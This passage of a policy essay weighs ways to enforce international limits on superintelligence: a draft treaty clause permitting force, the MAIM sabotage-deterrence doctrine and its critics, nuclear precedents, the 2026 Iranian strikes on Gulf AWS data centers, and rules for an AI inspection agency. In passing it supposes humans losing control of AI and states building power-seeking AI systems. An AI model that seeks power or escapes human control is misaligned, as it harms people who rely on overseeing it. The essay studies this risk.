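Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force implicit. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the treaty and think a clear threat deters better. Some governments might wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them, and so would not be restrained by fear of the technology itself. Writing down the power to use force also let Scher and colleagues attach limits to it. This argument is sensible if states would attack in any case. But if some of them would otherwise hesitate, a treaty that promises them freedom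 from reprisals could make attacks more common.

### What the 2026 think-tank report recommended

The idea of striking data centers reached the Washington policy debate in late summer 2026. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident-monitoring site, attributed such a proposal to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and said it was widely criticized as reckless.

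CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the United States and China. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. One of its nine recommendations is that Washington run an exercise to work out at what point and how it might step in to keep China from getting AGI. Another is that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The executive summary does not mention strikes.

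The talk of strikes had some basis. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, who wrote the report, said at an online event that the Pentagon and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Press coverage listed strikes on Chinese data centers among these measures. But preparing to decide whether to strike is different from recommending a strike, and the preparation could just as well persuade officials that an attack would fail or start a war.

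The report also gives reasons for restraint. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might not always succeed. It describes China's approach as a messy mix in which AGI is a rising priority but not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Both points weaken the first step of the argument for MAIM. If AGI brings power slowly and unevenly, a rival has less to fear from being second and more time to respond without force. In an earlier commentary, CNAS (2025) had complained that debate was splitting between a crash program to build AGI and military preemption to stop everyone from building it.

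### Limits without a right to attack

Others want states to agree on limits and check on each other without claiming a right to attack. Most of the MIRI draft could remain without Article XII. States could still track chips, send inspectors and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also sanction violators and refuse to sell them chips, which would seriously hurt them while training a leading system still takes thousands of chips.

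Hendrycks and Khoja object that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a strong way to detect and stop violations. The Cold War is a partial counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic arms that let each side check the other's compliance, and neither needed a clause authorizing it to bomb a violator. But each also had thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at the other, so those treaties do not show that cooperation works without a background threat.

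According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more discussions. CNAS recommends using such channels to talk about AGI.

Calls in 2026 to slow AI development mostly concern companies and their own governments. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In November, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training. Tools could reveal that a country had broken an agreed limit, and a law could restrain the companies subject to it, but neither would determine what one government should do when another breaks the limit.

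In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, an international authority that could inspect AI systems and require audits. If this authority followed the IAEA's procedure, its board would refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, and only the Council could authorize force.

Such an agency would avoid the main legal difficulty with Article XII, because Council decisions bind every UN member, including states that had refused to join an AI treaty. The Council could also lawfully act before anyone had built a superintelligence. Other governments would see the evidence before an attack instead of reading the attacker's statement afterwards. To keep up with the technology, the agency would need a stricter referral rule than the IAEA has. The IAEA's Board made its second noncompliance finding against Iran on 12 June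 2025 and did not refer it to the Council until 9 September 2026. An intelligence recursion that took months could be over in that time.

The veto is a harder problem because the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, are both permanent members of the Security Council, so it could never order measures against either of them. It could act against a smaller country if the two agreed and no other permanent member objected. That would still be useful, because a halt by the two leaders would achieve little if a third country carried on. MIRI's Executive Council would also be unable to act against either leader. Article XII gets around this only by letting a state attack on its own judgment, which would mean attacking a nuclear power if the violator were the United States or China.

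## Whether the nuclear record carries over to AI

People who propose attacks on data centers often rely on nuclear precedents. Yudkowsky cited Osirak, and Hendrycks and Khoja cited the American campaign against Iran's program. These precedents are useful only if an AI project resembles a nuclear program in the ways that matter to attackers and inspectors. In most of those ways, an AI project is closer to an enrichment plant than to a reactor.

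| | Reactor | Enrichment plant | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | The building and often its cooling system | The building, but not the level of enrichment | The building and its heat, but not what the chips are computing |
| What can survive an attack | Know-how, and fuel stored elsewhere | Uranium and spare centrifuges | Copies of the model, research methods, and chips elsewhere |
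| Shared measure of danger | Kilograms of plutonium | Kilograms and percentage of U-235 | Operations used in training, with no agreed limit |
| Typical owner | In the cases of attack, a state without nuclear weapons | The same | Companies in the United States and China |

### What outsiders can see

UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that large data centers are often the size of small cities and hard to hide. The shape and water pipes of the building at al-Kibar pointed to its purpose, but a data center looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a bank's website. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from a British defense think tank, adds that the big cloud companies do not publish who their clients are or where they host each client's work, and that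 the work can move between regions almost seamlessly.

Enrichment plants pose a similar problem, and the IAEA handles it by sending inspectors inside to take samples. An AI agency would also need inside access to check what the chips had been doing.

Without that access, governments would have to rely on spies. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that spying would be enough for MAIM's threats of sabotage to work. They say developers might spread training across many sites or hide it underground, and even an open project might be hard for a rival to assess. One of MAIM's authors replied in a comment under the article that rivals should watch for fully automated AI research, which they could detect because it would involve thousands of AI systems and probably take months.

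That may be true for a government with good sources inside the company. But other governments would have to accept that government's word, as they were asked to do over Iraq's weapons in 2003.

### What survives an attack

Iraq could not replace Osirak, because France had built it and would not supply another on the same terms. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The closest nuclear equivalent is Iran's stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium, which was also small and easy to move before the strikes, but inspectors knew almost to the kilogram how much there was. Nobody can count the copies of a file, so a government that surrenders one may have kept another.

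Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the owner of a bombed data center could rebuild it or continue training somewhere else. The delay from an attack depends on how fast the owner can replace its computers. Suppose a country plans to double its computing capacity every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of what it has. If construction continues on schedule, the country is back to its old capacity in about eleven months, and after three years it is only 11 percent below its original plan. If it can grow only in proportion to what survived, recovering its old capacity takes more than three years. This example is hypothetical and assumes no further attacks, but it shows why the share of computers destroyed is a poor guide to the delay. The owner could also give its remaining chips to its most important project, which might then lose very little time.

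Better algorithms would further reduce the effect of strikes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that improving algorithms does not require large concentrations of chips, so sabotage could slow AI progress but probably not stop it permanently. They expect developers will eventually be able to build systems more advanced than today's best without large data centers.

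Defenders of MAIM have two good replies. Weights are useless without chips to run them, so destroying chips still limits what a state can do with a model it has saved. A short delay may also matter more in AI than it did in Iraq. If a lead of a few months could become decisive, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a state could lose that lead by being delayed a few months.

Another reader who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's weights is a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is much less likely than a missile strike to start a war, but it leaves two governments with the dangerous system instead of one, the outcome that nuclear nonproliferation is meant to prevent. This is worse for anyone whose main fear is that humans will lose control of AI.

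### Whether there is a line to cross

The line in the nuclear case is less clear than people often assume. The NPT does not forbid enrichment to 90 percent, and the IAEA Board's 2025 finding against Iran was about undeclared sites, not the level of enrichment. Still, governments that disagree about Iran agree on what enrichment to 60 percent means and roughly how much more work a bomb would take, a relationship that is set by physics and will be the same in ten years.

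An AI agency could count the operations used to train a model, but better methods would make any fixed limit obsolete, so governments would have to keep renegotiating it while their companies pressed for exemptions. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a country approaches superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war. They add that governments now regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable, so MAIM would require both attitudes to reverse.

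Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. They would draw the line at fully automated AI research and let governments clarify it through regular talks. They also argue that the law makes good use of imprecise words such as "reasonable". But a court hears both sides before deciding what was reasonable, while under MAIM the state that feels threatened decides for itself.

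They add that if talks fail, a state can use early and limited sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. Elsewhere they say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage could make a project slower and more expensive, but it would be a poor way to communicate, because a company whose training run failed for unknown reasons would not know which government had objected, or to what.

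### Striking a nuclear power

Israel and the United States attacked the nuclear programs of states that had no nuclear weapons. India, which could expect Pakistan to strike Indian nuclear plants in return, dropped its plans to attack Pakistan's program. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, each of which could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's threats. They note that in 2018 the US government declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, so American leaders might treat a Chinese threat as a bluff. The United States could also refuse to live under such threats. It could promise massive retaliation, strengthen its data centers and, in a reversal of inspection, make its progress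 harder for China to follow. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which depends on the ability to retaliate. MAIM requires only that a state can disrupt an AI project before it succeeds. This answers the objection that the two kinds of deterrence differ, but a state that wants to disrupt a project still has to consider how the project's owner will respond. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the American threat of a nuclear response deters cyberattacks on the power grid. If so, it might also deter an attack on the country's most valuable data centers.

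Much therefore depends on whether covert sabotage remains possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may not. Governments will probably protect important AI projects much better than companies do now, and the projects could use their own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. If these defenses became strong enough to stop sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. A government might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

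They do not conclude that states should give up deterrence. A race to build AGI would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. Deterrence might at least gain time for safety research, although they worry that states in such a standoff would have more reason to build AI systems that seek power.

The nuclear record is a better guide to what might happen if a smaller country without nuclear weapons broke an AI limit that the United States and China both supported. Attackers could expect a weaker response, as Israel did from Iraq and Syria. But the Security Council would also be easier to use against such a country, so the case for acting without it is weakest where a strike would be most feasible. A strike could start a nuclear war in the cases where a veto makes the Council useless.

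### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

The war of 2026 provided the first evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centers. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company. In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS site damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

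Cloud companies protect against accidents by dividing a region into several "availability zones", so that the others can take over if one fails. This time several failed together, and Tech Policy Press lists three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing company Careem among the businesses that reported outages.

Iran later claimed two more attacks on Amazon in Bahrain. After the first, in April, Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility (UNN, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub there (Kamiar 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*).

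Recovery was slow and in some places impossible. At the end of April, Amazon expected it to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and gave no date for restoring normal service. News reports mostly attribute the losses to the drone attacks in early March, but later attacks may have contributed to the damage in Bahrain.

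These events support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centers are vulnerable. A few cheap drones disabled some of them for more than six months. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand.

The Gulf attacks also support the critics. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that, according to AWS, most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they had copied in time. The permanent losses fell on customers whose only copy was in the damaged buildings. A government or company that expected an attack on its AI project would keep copies elsewhere. The Gulf attacks are only a partial test, however, because moving a large training run requires thousands of spare chips and would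 be harder than moving a bank's software.

The UAE is now considering underground data centers to protect them from attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Iraq and Iran hid or buried nuclear plants for the same reason. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on data centers staying exposed. Governments that have seen data centers burn may be reluctant to leave their own vulnerable.

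Iran gave military and retaliatory reasons for attacking Amazon's data centers and was not enforcing a limit on AI. It had no finding from any agency, and it did not accuse Amazon of building a dangerous system or tell the company how to avoid an attack. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* treats the March strikes as part of an armed conflict that Iran began with the UAE and Bahrain when it bombarded them. Iranian state television said the purpose was to identify how the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the Guard described the April attack as retaliation for assassinations. The Guard described the July attack as a response to the American strike on the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. On the day the Guard announced the July attack,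 Iranian diplomats in Vienna asked the IAEA and the Security Council to condemn the strike on Darkhovin.

In wartime, a data center is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker has to treat it as civilian. Just Security found no public evidence that any military was using the Amazon sites, and noted that an attacker has to establish a building's role before bombing it. A state that attacked a data center on a guess about what its chips were training would face much the same objection.

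American and Israeli forces quickly responded in kind, reportedly bombing at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March, and Iranian news agencies then published a list of dozens of facilities they called suitable targets, according to Lawfare, a US site on national security law. This suggests that an attacker with data centers of its own should expect to lose some. But all three countries were already at war, so it does not show how a state at peace would react.

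### Rules for an AI agency

If governments created an inspection agency for AI, they could try to avoid the failures of the nuclear procedure by adopting five rules, each of which would address one failure. The nuclear system never fully had any of these rules, so its record shows what happened without them but cannot prove that they would work.

The agency could have a fixed deadline for referral. For example, its head could be required to report a violation to the Security Council thirty days after finding it, unless the board had voted that the state had corrected it. This would prevent a delay like the fifteen months that the IAEA's Board took in Iran's case. It would not have stopped Israel, which attacked the day after the finding, but a government considering an attack would at least know when the Council would receive the case. However, negotiators would lose time and flexibility,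 and members who feared a crisis might vote against the finding to avoid triggering the deadline. A great power might also refuse because it wants to choose when to refer a case. The United States and its European partners used the threat of referral as leverage over Iran, and they could not bargain with that threat if referral happened automatically on a set date.

Members could also agree on the consequences in advance. Nothing obliged the Security Council to act on the Syrian referral in 2011, and it took no measures. An AI treaty could contain a scale of penalties, from an immediate inspection for a small breach of a limit to a halt in chip sales for a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few people have proposed concrete ways to enforce AI agreements, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They think penalties might have to be very strong and apply even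 to small violations. That would be hard on a company that exceeded a limit by mistake, and fear of such cases could lead governments to set the penalties too low. The 2015 Iran deal had a mechanism for restoring UN sanctions. It formally restored them, but it did not get inspectors into the bombed plants. A great power would also hesitate to promise penalties that might fall on its own companies or on an ally.

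The third rule would prevent any one state from blocking a decision. The IAEA's Board already works this way, but the Council does not, as the veto over the Iran sanctions monitors showed. An AI agency could order inspections and find violations by majority vote, with the accused state abstaining, but the Council would still decide whether to use force. The main risk is that an outvoted great power would leave the agency and inspectors would lose access to its data centers. The United States and China would probably reject the rule for that reason, and because most members would have no advanced AI of their own and little to lose from strict rulings. The two countries might accept a weaker version, in which neither could stop the agency from publishing its inspectors' findings.

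Members could promise not to attack a site while inspectors had full access to it. Iran, which had no such promise, has used the bombing of inspected plants as a reason to keep inspectors out. The promise would have to lapse if the owner obstructed an inspection, or a state could use it to protect forbidden work. Protected sites would also have to exclude military work, because governments would hardly promise to spare computers that were helping an enemy fight. RUSI notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the US military. UNIDIR asks whether the duty to protect civilians already requires states to separate military from civilian computing. Separating them would be expensive, and the United States might refuse to give up military use of commercial data centers or the option of attacking an enemy's. Supporters of MAIM might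 also object, because the promise would weaken the threat they rely on.

The last rule would require a government to give its intelligence to the inspectors before it acted. The United States and Israel did not do this over al-Kibar, and so lost the chance to confront Syria while the reactor was intact. Inspectors could test the evidence and might find that a suspicion was unfounded. But sharing intelligence could expose a spy, and a leak would do more harm than in the nuclear case, because a developer can copy or delete files within hours, while Syria could not have moved a reactor. The agency would therefore need to be able to inspect a site within about a day of receiving the information. Intelligence services in any country would resist sharing, and a great power would have a further reason to refuse, because its evidence could reveal how deeply it had penetrated a rival's AI companies.
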